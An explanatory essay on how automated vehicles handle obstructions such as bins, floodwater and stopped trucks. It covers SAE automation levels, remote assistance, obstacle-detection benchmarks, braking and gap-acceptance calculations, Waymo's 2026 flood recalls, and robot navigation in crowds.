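# Driverless cars and blocked roads: why automated vehicles struggle where human drivers improvise

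## A bin in the road: the problem and the terms

A driverless car is one that an automated driving system operates with nobody inside whose job is to take over. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers as part of a fleet. Waymo, a Google subsidiary and the leading American operator, had nearly 4,000 of them in 15 metropolitan areas by the summer of 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. On an ordinary street, a driverless car follows its lane, keeps its distance and stops at red lights. A blocked road is a different sort of problem, because human drivers get past one with a mixture of abilities, only some of which are driving skills.

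In an invented example, the wind blows a wheeled rubbish bin off the pavement and into one lane of a narrow two-way street. A solid line, which drivers may not ordinarily cross, runs down the centre. The lane is 3 metres wide and the approaching car is 2 metres wide. If the bin stands near the kerb and takes up 60 centimetres of the lane, the car has 2.4 metres to pass through, or 20 centimetres to spare on each side. If the bin lies across the lane and takes up 1.5 metres, the car can only get by with at least half a metre of its width over the line.

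The bin is an obstruction, meaning anything that prevents a car from continuing in its lane as planned. Floodwater, a stopped lorry or a crowd would also count. A closure, by contrast, is a road that people have shut with cones, signs or gestures, even if nothing solid is in the way. Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars after nearly a dozen incidents in which its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes, as Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

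### What a human driver can do

A person at the wheel has at least six ways of dealing with the bin.

| Option | What it takes | Kind of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | An estimate of whether the bin will move: another gust, or an owner coming down the drive | Driving skill |
| Steer round it within the lane | An exact sense of the car's width, and fine control at low speed | Driving skill |
| Cross the centre line | A clear view of the oncoming lane, and a judgement that the rule may give way here | Driving skill and discretion |
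| Reverse, or turn and take another street | Manoeuvring in a tight space, attention to whoever has pulled up behind, knowledge of the local streets | Driving skill, sometimes improvisation |
| Ask a bystander to shift it | Speech, and a guess about who is willing and able | Improvisation |
| Get out and move it | Hands and legs, and a judgement that it is safe to step into the road | Physical action |

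Driving skill means controlling the car and understanding the traffic around it. Drivers need that understanding even to decide whether to wait behind a stopped vehicle. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the one-way streets of his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a stopped vehicle blocks everyone behind it. He takes the first side street if he is behind a garbage truck, because it will stop again every few yards, but he waits behind a delivery truck, because it probably won't stop again soon after it moves. The two blockages look much alike from the car behind, so a driver needs to know what each truck is there to do to make the better choice.

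Discretion is judgement about when a driver may set a rule aside, or about how a vague rule applies. Traffic rules can conflict. For example, drivers should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, so a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will break one rule or the other. Waymo's cars now cross the line in that situation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). It is harder to establish whether the software does so in the right cases.

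Improvisation means finding a way through without a prepared procedure. Brooks once drove to the end of his own one-way street and found that construction had closed the road he meant to turn into. The other arm of the junction was one-way against him. His only fully legal choice was to stop there, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. This took discretion, because he broke a rule, and improvisation, because he had to work out a route that no map offered.

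As engineers learn, they can turn situations that call for improvisation into routines. When police cars or fire engines block a street, a human driver improvises a way to turn round. Waymo (2023) developed a routine for this situation and found that first responders (police, fire and ambulance crews) were more reassured when the car began its multipoint turn in reverse. The company also claimed that its system resolved the vast majority of stops without assistance. This is the company's own account, and it predates most of the fleet's growth.

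Physical action is the simplest of the four. New software can give a car more manoeuvres and change how it treats a centre line, but it cannot enable the car to pick up a bin.

### How an automated driving system meets the bin

Engineers have traditionally built these systems as a chain of stages. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and produces a list of objects with their positions and types. The bin might appear in the list as a bin, or only as an unidentified object about a metre long.

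Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. A bin is harder to predict than a wall because the bin has wheels and the wind is still blowing. People are harder still because they respond to the car. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2023) reviewed 18 hours of YouTube footage of self-driving cars. In one of their examples, a family of four stands at a kerb where there is no pedestrian crossing, and the two adults react when the car slows down. Predicting what the family will do therefore requires taking into account what the car is about to do.

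Planning then computes a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law. In the bin case, stopping, squeezing past and crossing the line are alternative plans. Control turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. A mistake at an early stage affects the later ones. If perception has mistaken the bin for a crouching child, even a sound planner will make the car wait a long time for no reason. Some newer designs replace several stages with a single trained network, but the system still has to do each of these jobs.

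The system also assigns a level of confidence to what it detects, forecasts and plans. When confidence is low, the vehicle usually slows down or stops.

### The driving task, its limits and the fallback

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The document divides driving into operational functions such as steering and braking, tactical ones such as planning a manoeuvre or responding to an object, and strategic ones such as choosing a destination. Operational and tactical functions together make up the "dynamic driving task". An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis.

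Dealing with the bin is a tactical problem. SAE International's list of tactical driving functions includes sounding the horn, signalling and gesturing, but not getting out of the vehicle. A system can therefore perform the entire driving task as SAE defines it and still be unable to move the bin, which any able-bodied driver could get out and do.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as particular roads, weather, speeds or hours of the day. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The system drives while the vehicle is inside this domain. The level of automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full), determines what happens when the vehicle reaches the edge of the domain or a component breaks.

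At level 3 the system does the driving but may call on a person to take over. In SAE International's example, a motorway feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the car, who then steers round the wreckage. At level 4, the level that matters for robotaxis, the system has no such person to rely on, so it must supply its own fallback, meaning what it does when it cannot continue the trip as planned. The same applies at level 5, where the system is not limited to a domain.

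The fallback at level 4 ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. How the vehicle stops depends on the vehicle and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, an entry by the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot. A proposal from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society to split the term in two shows that there is disagreement about whether a stop in a live traffic lane qualifies.

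A bin in the road does not fit this scheme well. In the strict sense, a fallback follows either a system failure or an exit from the operational design domain. Here nothing in the car has failed, and the car is still within its domain unless the developer has made a passable lane one of the domain's conditions. So the car can be stuck without either trigger applying. The standard term for the help it might get at that point is remote assistance.

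### Advice from a distance, and driving from a distance

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the distant human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. BSI (2023) excludes the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance. Under the definition used by Australia's National Transport Commission, a remote driver could even be standing beside the car with a console.

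SAE International illustrates remote assistance with a case much like the bin. A level 4 car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car had only failed to recognise the object, so identifying it solved the problem. A bin would still block the road after the assistant had identified it. The assistant might then send the car a path round it, as in another example from the same document, where the blockage is unannounced roadworks. If no acceptable path exists, the assistant has no further advice to give.

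In practice, advising a car is hard to separate from driving it. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman says an assistant's duties might include deciding when a car should start across a one-lane bridge after two vehicles arrive together. An assistant who decides this is making the judgement on which safety depends, even without steering the car.

### The argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument about what a driverless service needs:

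1. New kinds of obstruction will keep appearing.
2. Some of them call for judgement or physical action that the car lacks.
3. Stopping and waiting can itself do harm.
4. Human help may come too late to prevent that harm.

Therefore a driverless service needs more than the ability to stop.

One reason to expect new obstructions to keep appearing is the distance driverless fleets cover. A Waymo spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the company's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, an event that occurs once in ten million miles should have happened about ten times, though most people would never meet it in a lifetime of driving. The industry calls such situations edge cases, and *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) argues that there are too many to train a system on all of them. As Waymo has spread to more cities, its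 cars keep meeting situations for which they have "no script", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On the Fourth of July, when a crowd of more than 100,000 left a fireworks show in San Francisco, robotaxis blocked intersections and at least two drove over exploding fireworks, Entrepreneur reported. Not every hard case is unusual, however. In a letter that same month, a federal regulator objected that emergency scenes are neither rare nor extreme.

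The bin example was chosen to show the roles of judgement and physical action. A car may lack judgement only for now but never be able to act physically, and this difference affects how long it stays true that automated vehicles struggle where human drivers improvise. Waymo's cars, for example, once lacked the judgement to cross a double yellow line but later acquired it.

A stopped driverless car can cause trouble without hitting anything. In an early case in San Francisco in April 2022, a fire engine on an emergency call tried to use the opposing lane to pass a double-parked garbage truck, but a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, was in the way, according to IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Autonomous Car Blocks Fire Truck on Emergency Call* (2022). Tandon and colleagues describe a graver case in Austin, Texas, in 2026, when a robotaxi reportedly stopped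 in the roadway and obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting. The three deaths they mention resulted from the shooting, and they do not estimate how much harm the obstruction caused.

The last premise is about time. Tandon and colleagues point out that emergency crews make decisions in seconds, while getting a stopped car to move may mean reaching a remote assistant or having someone take over the controls. Either way, the crew has an extra job during an emergency. A ten-minute delay caused by a bin on a quiet street is a nuisance, but it could be much more serious if an ambulance were stuck behind the car.

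This argument could be sound even if Waymo is exactly right in its claim, reported by Entrepreneur, that its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It could fail if developers came to handle nearly every obstruction in software, including bins, if stops proved harmless almost everywhere, or if remote staff responded so quickly that harm rarely had time to build up. Even if the argument holds, it doesn't settle whether the extra provision should be a better-informed choice of where to stop, faster remote help, or a person who can reach the street and move the bin.

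## Recognising an obstruction

Before a driverless car can wait for the bin, squeeze past it or cross the line, its software has to detect that something is in the road. It then has to determine what the thing is, whether it is solid, whether it will move, and whether the car could drive over or through it. Correctly labelling a parked car answers nearly all of these questions, because cars are solid, stay put unless somebody drives them, and should not be driven over. For most other obstructions, a correct label answers fewer of them.

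| | Is something there? | What is it? | Is it solid? | Will it move? | Can the car drive over or through it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Obvious | A familiar type | Yes | Only with a driver | No |
| Rolling bin | Obvious when close | Often unfamiliar, especially on its side | Yes | With the next gust | No |
| Plastic bag | Small and changes shape | Easy to confuse with other litter | Only if it has something in it | With any breeze | Usually |
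| Fallen branch | Thin parts are easy to miss | No two look alike | Thick end yes, twigs hardly | Rarely | Depends on its thickness |
| Standing water | Can look like wet road | Puddle or flood | No | It may be flowing | Depends on its depth |

Correctly identifying an object as a bag doesn't establish whether it is safe to drive over, because the bag could be empty or full of rubble. Water is harder to judge. It can stall a car or carry it away even though it isn't solid, and the danger depends on its depth, while the car's sensors detect its surface. Shallow-looking water can also hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

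Familiar objects can also cause problems. In 2024 Waymo recalled its software after two robotaxis hit a truck under tow in Phoenix (SFist, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*, 2026). A truck is easy to recognise, but one under tow goes where the tow vehicle pulls it, which may not be the direction it faces.

### Objects outside the trained categories

Camera software commonly assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of categories, which is called semantic segmentation. Cityscapes, a collection of street images that many researchers use for training, has 19 categories, such as road, car and person. A model trained this way has no option for "none of these", so it assigns the pixels of a fallen refrigerator to whichever category fits best. Researchers call such an object out-of-distribution, meaning that it lies outside the data the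 model was trained on.

Lidar can detect an object without classifying it, because it measures distance. If a sensor 2 metres above a flat road sends out a beam that should meet the surface 40 metres ahead, but the reflection comes back from 35 metres, the beam has hit something at least 25 centimetres tall. Radar also measures distance, as well as the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, and it works well in darkness and rain. But its resolution is low, and plastic and dry wood reflect radio waves much more weakly than metal does, so it is better suited to finding a parked car than a plastic bin or a branch.

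Software can misclassify an object that the sensor has detected. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a scan of an armchair standing in the road. The laser had hit the armchair, but an ordinary segmentation model labelled the points as road. One precaution is a separate check that treats anything rising above the road surface as an obstacle, whatever its label. This check would catch the armchair, but it would also stop the car unnecessarily for many empty bags.

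Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the model itself flag what it can't reliably classify. The simplest method treats a pixel as suspect if no category gets a high probability, but models often give high probabilities to the wrong category. Another uses a second model, trained on ordinary roads, to redraw the scene, and then looks for places where the drawing differs from the photograph. A third, called outlier exposure, pastes unrelated objects into the training images so that the model learns not to give any category a high probability for them.

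Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe a method that needs no retraining. It draws an outline round the region that an existing model has marked as road. Any area inside the outline that the model did not mark as road becomes a candidate obstacle. The method then cuts that patch out of the photograph and passes it to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, along with descriptions of the 19 known categories, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one description matches with a confidence above 0.8, the method treats the patch as an ordinary road user. Otherwise it marks the patch as an anomaly. The CLIP check removes many false alarms, but a confident wrong match would also remove a real obstacle.

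For lidar, Li and colleagues had to create unfamiliar objects artificially, since scans of real ones are scarce. They took patches of road from ordinary scans, raised some of the points into smooth random lumps, and trained the model to treat the lumps as foreign. They also used the unlabelled objects in existing scans, but with a weaker training signal, because these are largely a few repetitive things such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. A detector trained on them tends to learn those things instead of learning to recognise unfamiliar objects in general. Li and colleagues also added a component that corrects for the bias towards common categories, because road and buildings supply most of the points in a scan and bicycles very few.

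### How researchers test the detectors

The early public tests used photographs. Fishyscapes (2019) combines images from Lost and Found, a set showing small objects on roads, with Cityscapes scenes that have objects pasted into them. RoadAnomaly, from the same year, has 60 images of things such as animals, rocks and debris. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track for anomalies of all kinds and another for small obstacles on the road, some photographed at night or in bad weather.

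The table shows three of the methods that Yan and Elger compare, using two of the usual measures. "Confidence only" is the simple check on the model's highest probability, and residual pattern learning uses outlier exposure. Average precision summarises, across all sensitivity settings, how many of the pixels that a detector flags really belong to an unfamiliar object, and a perfect score is 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags by mistake when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

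| Test | Method | Average precision | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | Confidence only | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| | Residual pattern learning | 70.6% | 2.5% |
| | Yan and Elger | 75.0% | 11.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Confidence only | 43.4% | 3.8% |
| | Residual pattern learning | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| | Yan and Elger | 93.2% | 0.4% |
| RoadAnomaly | Confidence only | 20.6% | 68.4% |
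| | Residual pattern learning | 71.6% | 17.7% |
| | Yan and Elger | 75.6% | 28.9% |

Yan and Elger's method has the best average precision of any they list on the Lost and Found images, but its false-positive rate there is more than four times that of residual pattern learning. Its rate of 11.2% means 112,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an image with a million ordinary ones. The false-positive rate is arguably the more important measure for a car that has to catch nearly everything. The samples are also small, with 100 images for the Lost and Found figures and 30 for the SegmentMeIfYouCan figures.

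*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a test set of real road obstacles in lidar scans because existing tests dealt mainly with images. It contains 72 driving sequences, with objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. A baseline that pools the predictions of several networks reached an average precision of only 6.94% on the validation sequences, according to *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). By April 2026, Li and colleagues had reached 61.31% on the test sequences, more than ten times the previous best result there. A detector at that level still either misses many of the points on unfamiliar objects or raises many false alarms.

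These figures don't measure how often a robotaxi misses things in the road. The tests score single pixels or laser points, while a working car combines several sensors and gets many looks at the same object as it approaches. The tests also cover only part of the car's task. In the photographic tests, an object counts as an anomaly if it belongs to none of the 19 categories, so a system could score perfectly without distinguishing an empty bag from a concrete block, which a car must do to decide when to brake.

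### Deciding to brake

Suppose the software has found something ahead and cannot tell whether it is solid. Let p be the probability that it is, H the cost of hitting a solid object, and S the cost of stopping for a harmless one. Driving on costs p × H on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × S. The car should therefore stop when

p × H > (1 − p) × S, or equivalently when p > S / (H + S).

If hitting a solid object is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the chance of a solid object is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If 20 of 10,000 bags in the road have something solid inside, the chance for each bag is 0.2%, so the car stops for all of them. It makes 9,980 needless stops, but driving over every bag would have meant 20 collisions, which are as bad as 20,000 needless stops. Stopping is the better policy even though it is unnecessary 99.8% of the time, so a well-designed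 car will often stop for harmless things, which can look stupid to a passenger or the driver behind.

The values for harm are invented, and they depend on the situation. On a quiet street, a needless stop wastes a few seconds. In fast traffic, a sudden stop may cause the car behind to hit the robotaxi. If that risk raises the harm of a needless stop from 1 to 50, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. Hitting the object is also worse at higher speed, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy. If the harm of hitting it rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, still twelve times the figure for the quiet street. The same bag at the same probability can therefore justify a stop on the quiet street but not in fast traffic.

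Besides stopping or carrying on, the car can slow down to give itself time for a better look. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 140 metres from 65. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, eight or nine of them hit a bin 60 centimetres wide side by side at 20 metres, but only one does at 140. On a fast road, the software therefore has to begin braking on very little evidence or risk having to brake hard later.

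The calculation depends on an accurate value of p, and small probabilities are difficult to check. If the software gives 10,000 objects a 0.1% chance of being solid, about ten should be solid, and a developer needs a great many encounters to check this. If the software estimated 0.05% when the true probability was 0.2%, the car would drive over the bag.

Real systems do make the mistake of driving on. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones, partly because their software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

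### Driving into floodwater

The best-documented cases of driverless cars driving on when they should have stopped involve water. In San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo got stuck in high water at a street corner on 4 April 2026. On 20 April, another empty Waymo entered a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) put rainfall at the city's airport on 20 April at 4.42 inches (112 millimetres).

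In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted on 6 May, Waymo stated that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The company described the defect as affecting its cars on higher-speed roads, where they might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. The report does not give a cause for the defect.

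By the reasoning above, water that is "potentially untraversable" should easily meet any sensible threshold for stopping. Slowing down helps with a bag because the car sees it better as it gets closer. It helps much less with water, because the depth stays hidden and a current can still push a slow car off the road.

The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles that could run without a driver on the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system. A recall here is a formal declaration of a defect and a plan to correct it, and the cars did not have to go back to a factory. Waymo had applied an interim remedy to all of them on 20 April, the day of the accident. It narrowed the operational design domain by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did not correct how a car responded to water it had already detected,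 and Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy once it existed.

The interim measures failed in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May, a weather station there recorded 4.27 inches (108 millimetres) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026), and an empty Waymo stalled with water up to its headlights. Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

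Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo during the same storm. Her car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first got into trouble in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars got through on the left.

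If Knudsen is right about the speed, the second of these stops was a different failure from the one in San Antonio, where the software detected the water and the car slowed. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has either failed to detect the water or classified it as shallow enough to cross, and a rule to stop for dangerous water would not help in either case.

Human drivers make this mistake as well. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that the Atlanta flood completely submerged several ordinary cars. But the drivers in the left-hand lane under Knudsen's bridge did better than her robotaxi. The recall report gives no count of the flooded roads that Waymo's cars avoided, so it doesn't show whether the cars enter floodwater more or less often than people do.

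Making the cars more cautious brings back the opposite error of stopping unnecessarily. Some earlier Waymo cars had stopped in traffic for small puddles, and SFist guesses that the flooding defect was an over-correction for this, though it cites no evidence from Waymo. Witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today said that in early May a Waymo stalled at water on an Austin road while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty.

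Waymo responded more broadly by taking its cars off the streets in bad weather. By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Service for paying passengers in San Antonio resumed only in September, after Waymo had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

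The problem recurred on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and robotaxis stopped in them. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other cars drove round it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). This time the cars seem to have stopped rather than drive through water that at least some human drivers were prepared to cross, although videos of the scene can't show how deep it was. Waymo suspended the service that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company did so again across the Bay Area on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms.

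This kind of pause works only for floods that someone can forecast. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a broken water main.

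## Deciding whether to wait, pass or turn back

Suppose the software has recognised the bin as solid, and the car has stopped behind it. The planner can now keep the car there, steer it round the bin or turn it back.

### How a planner compares manoeuvres

A typical planner generates many possible paths for the next several seconds, each with its own speeds, including the option of standing still. It rejects paths that the car could not physically follow or that would hit the bin, and scores the rest for collision risk, broken rules, discomfort and delay. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second, until the planner repeats the process with new sensor data. Engineers call this receding horizon planning because the end of the planned period keeps moving forward.

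The result depends on how the planner combines the scores. It can add them up. If each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and crossing the line adds 60, a planner that keeps a running total of the delay will hold the car back for a minute and then cross. A planner can instead rank the rules strictly, so that no amount of delay outweighs a rule ranked above it.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that ranks its rules, and tests it on a road with a stationary car ahead. If the automated car is going too fast to stop and there is a gap in the next lane, it changes lanes. If another vehicle is in that gap, the planner sets aside one of its rules and passes on the shoulder. If the automated car is going slowly enough to stop in time, it stops. If the stationary car is double-parked and leaves enough room, the planner steers round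 it without leaving the lane.

Stopping in time avoids the crash, but leaves the car waiting behind an obstacle, as in the bin example. If staying in the lane always ranks above making progress, the car will wait until the bin is moved. A planner with an eight-second horizon also can't compare a two-minute wait with a four-minute detour, because neither would be over in that time. Another part of the system has to estimate how long the blockage will last.

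### A queue or a blockage

*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) gives two examples of a car stuck between a solid line and a pavement. In one, a truck ahead is unloading for an uncertain and probably long time. In the other, the car ahead has broken down and may be there for hours. A human driver would wait a while, check the opposite lane and go round, though the law may not allow this. A driverless car can also mistake a queue for a blockage. If it pulls out to pass a line of vehicles at a red light, it ends up in the oncoming lane with no space to get back in.

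Human drivers use small clues to tell these cases apart and to estimate how long the wait will be and whether they can shorten it. Brooks gives several examples from his one-way streets. A ride-hailing driver waiting for a passenger will often move up after a soft toot. Brooks can recognise a texting driver from behind by the angle of the head, and that driver needs only a very gentle toot. Outside a home for the elderly, where someone may be helping a frail person into a car, any toot is rude. A plumber's van deserves a blast, because otherwise it could be there for many minutes.

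Sometimes the available clues don't show why another vehicle has stopped. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on training driving models, includes a street scene with written questions and answers about a black SUV in the next lane. According to the answers, the SUV could stop suddenly because of a pedestrian in front of it, the red signal or a queue. If it stays put after the signal turns green, the fact that it is stationary does not reveal the cause. It may be hiding a pedestrian or some other obstruction, which a passing car might detect only at short range.

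Time provides some evidence, though. Suppose that 90% of the stopped vehicles a car meets are in queues, which clear after 30 seconds on average, and that the other 10% will be there for hours. If the time a queue takes to clear follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a queue still hasn't moved after t seconds is e^(−t/30). The chance that the car is behind a lasting blockage is then

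0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−t/30)).

The probability of a blockage starts at 10% and rises to 23% after half a minute, 45% after a minute and 86% after two. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general: a car can become fairly sure that it faces a blockage just by waiting, though the wait delays it. A bin lying on its own is easier to judge because it can't be queuing at a red light.

### Waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic

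If the bin isn't going to move and the car needs part of the other lane to get past, it has to wait for a gap. In 1936 W. F. Adams worked out how long a pedestrian must wait, on average, to cross a stream of traffic, and the same formula applies to a car. If q is the number of oncoming cars per second and T is the required gap in seconds,

mean wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q.

The formula assumes that cars arrive at random, independently of one another. The chance that a gap lasts at least T seconds is then e^(−qT), so on average the waiting car lets e^(qT) − 1 gaps go by before a long enough one comes. Multiplying that number by the average length of the gaps that were too short gives the formula.

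With 300 oncoming cars an hour, one car comes every 12 seconds on average, so q is 1/12. The last column of the table gives how much clear road the car would have to see to know that the gap was long enough, assuming oncoming traffic travels at 30 miles an hour.

| Required gap | Chance that a given gap is long enough | Mean wait | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 37% | About 9 seconds | 160 metres |
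| 30 seconds | 8% | About 1 minute 44 seconds | 400 metres |
| 60 seconds | 0.7% | About 28 minutes | 800 metres |

Raising the required gap from 12 seconds to 60 makes it five times as long, but makes the wait nearly 200 times as long. A planner can reach 60 seconds without anyone choosing that figure if it has the car pass a bin at walking pace, assumes that an oncoming driver might be speeding, and allows for the bin to roll halfway through. Each precaution is reasonable by itself, but together they can turn a nine-second wait into one of nearly half an hour, which effectively closes the road to everyone behind the car. On a bend, the car may never see the 800 metres ahead that a 60-second gap requires, in which case it would wait indefinitely.

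In real traffic, drivers keep about two seconds apart and tend to bunch up, with longer gaps between the bunches, so cars don't arrive at random. *Adams' formula revised* (Cowan, 1984) derives a new formula that takes account of this. If the same 300 cars an hour come in bunches that average 1.6 cars, the new formula gives a mean wait of about 12 minutes for a 60-second gap and about 1 minute 16 seconds for a 30-second one. The wait for a 12-second gap is slightly longer than before, at about 10 seconds, partly because Cowan starts measuring the gap two seconds after the last car has gone by. *Modeling of Pedestrian Delays with Pulsed Vehicular Traffic Flow*, which draws on observations of 252 pedestrians crossing main roads in Sydney, found that a model with bunches can be more accurate than Adams's formula downstream of traffic lights. Bunching more than halves the longest wait in the table,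 but a car that waits behind a bin for 12 minutes still blocks the road.

Both formulas also assume that no oncoming driver slows down to let the waiting car through, though on a real street someone usually does long before 12 minutes have passed.

### The freezing robot

Roboticists ran into the same difficulty with robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves, even though there is usually a good way through.

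According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), one cause of freezing is the "uncertainty explosion", the growth in uncertainty about people's positions as a robot predicts further ahead. Suppose two pedestrians are walking towards a robot, 3 metres apart, and each could drift sideways at up to half a metre per second. After one second, the guaranteed gap between them is only 2 metres. After three seconds, no gap is guaranteed, although the pedestrians will probably still be 3 metres apart. If this uncertainty were the only cause of freezing, better predictions of each person's movements would solve the problem.

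Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that they would not. A planner of this type looks for the robot path r with the lowest expected cost, where the cost c includes the length of the path and penalties for collisions:

expected cost of r = average of c(r, everyone else's paths), weighted by how likely those paths are.

If the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, it would have no average to take and would only need to find a route between fixed paths. But each additional person takes up more of the floor, so even the best route gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty adds to the problem because the planner must then treat each person as taking up more space. Reducing uncertainty does help in a sparse crowd, as Trautman says, but in a dense one the robot freezes however good its predictions are. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force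 it into a long detour when they would gladly have let it through.

The mistake is in treating other people's paths as independent of the robot's. People in a crowd constantly adjust to one another, and a gap often opens because somebody has started to move into it. Trautman's cure is to predict everyone's paths jointly, with the robot as one member of the crowd. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them together. It then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair at each moment,

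1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α is the strength of the effect, which Trautman set between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths coincide, 0.4 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. Any future in which people walk into each other, or into the robot, therefore becomes very improbable. The futures that remain include ones in which the pedestrians move aside and the robot goes between them. The planner picks the most probable combination and has the robot follow its own part of it.

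Trautman tested a robot planner that modelled cooperation between people and the robot, in 488 lunchtime runs through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, it did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

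The method relies on people making room, and some of them won't. As the robot gets closer to someone who isn't yielding, Trautman's model stops predicting that the person will yield, and the robot goes round. (He rejected assuming that everybody will always give way, because that would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.) A car in traffic has less time for this correction than a robot in a dining hall. An oncoming car at 30 miles an hour covers 27 metres in the two seconds a robotaxi might take to work out that the other driver isn't slowing down, and by then the robotaxi may be halfway across the centre line.

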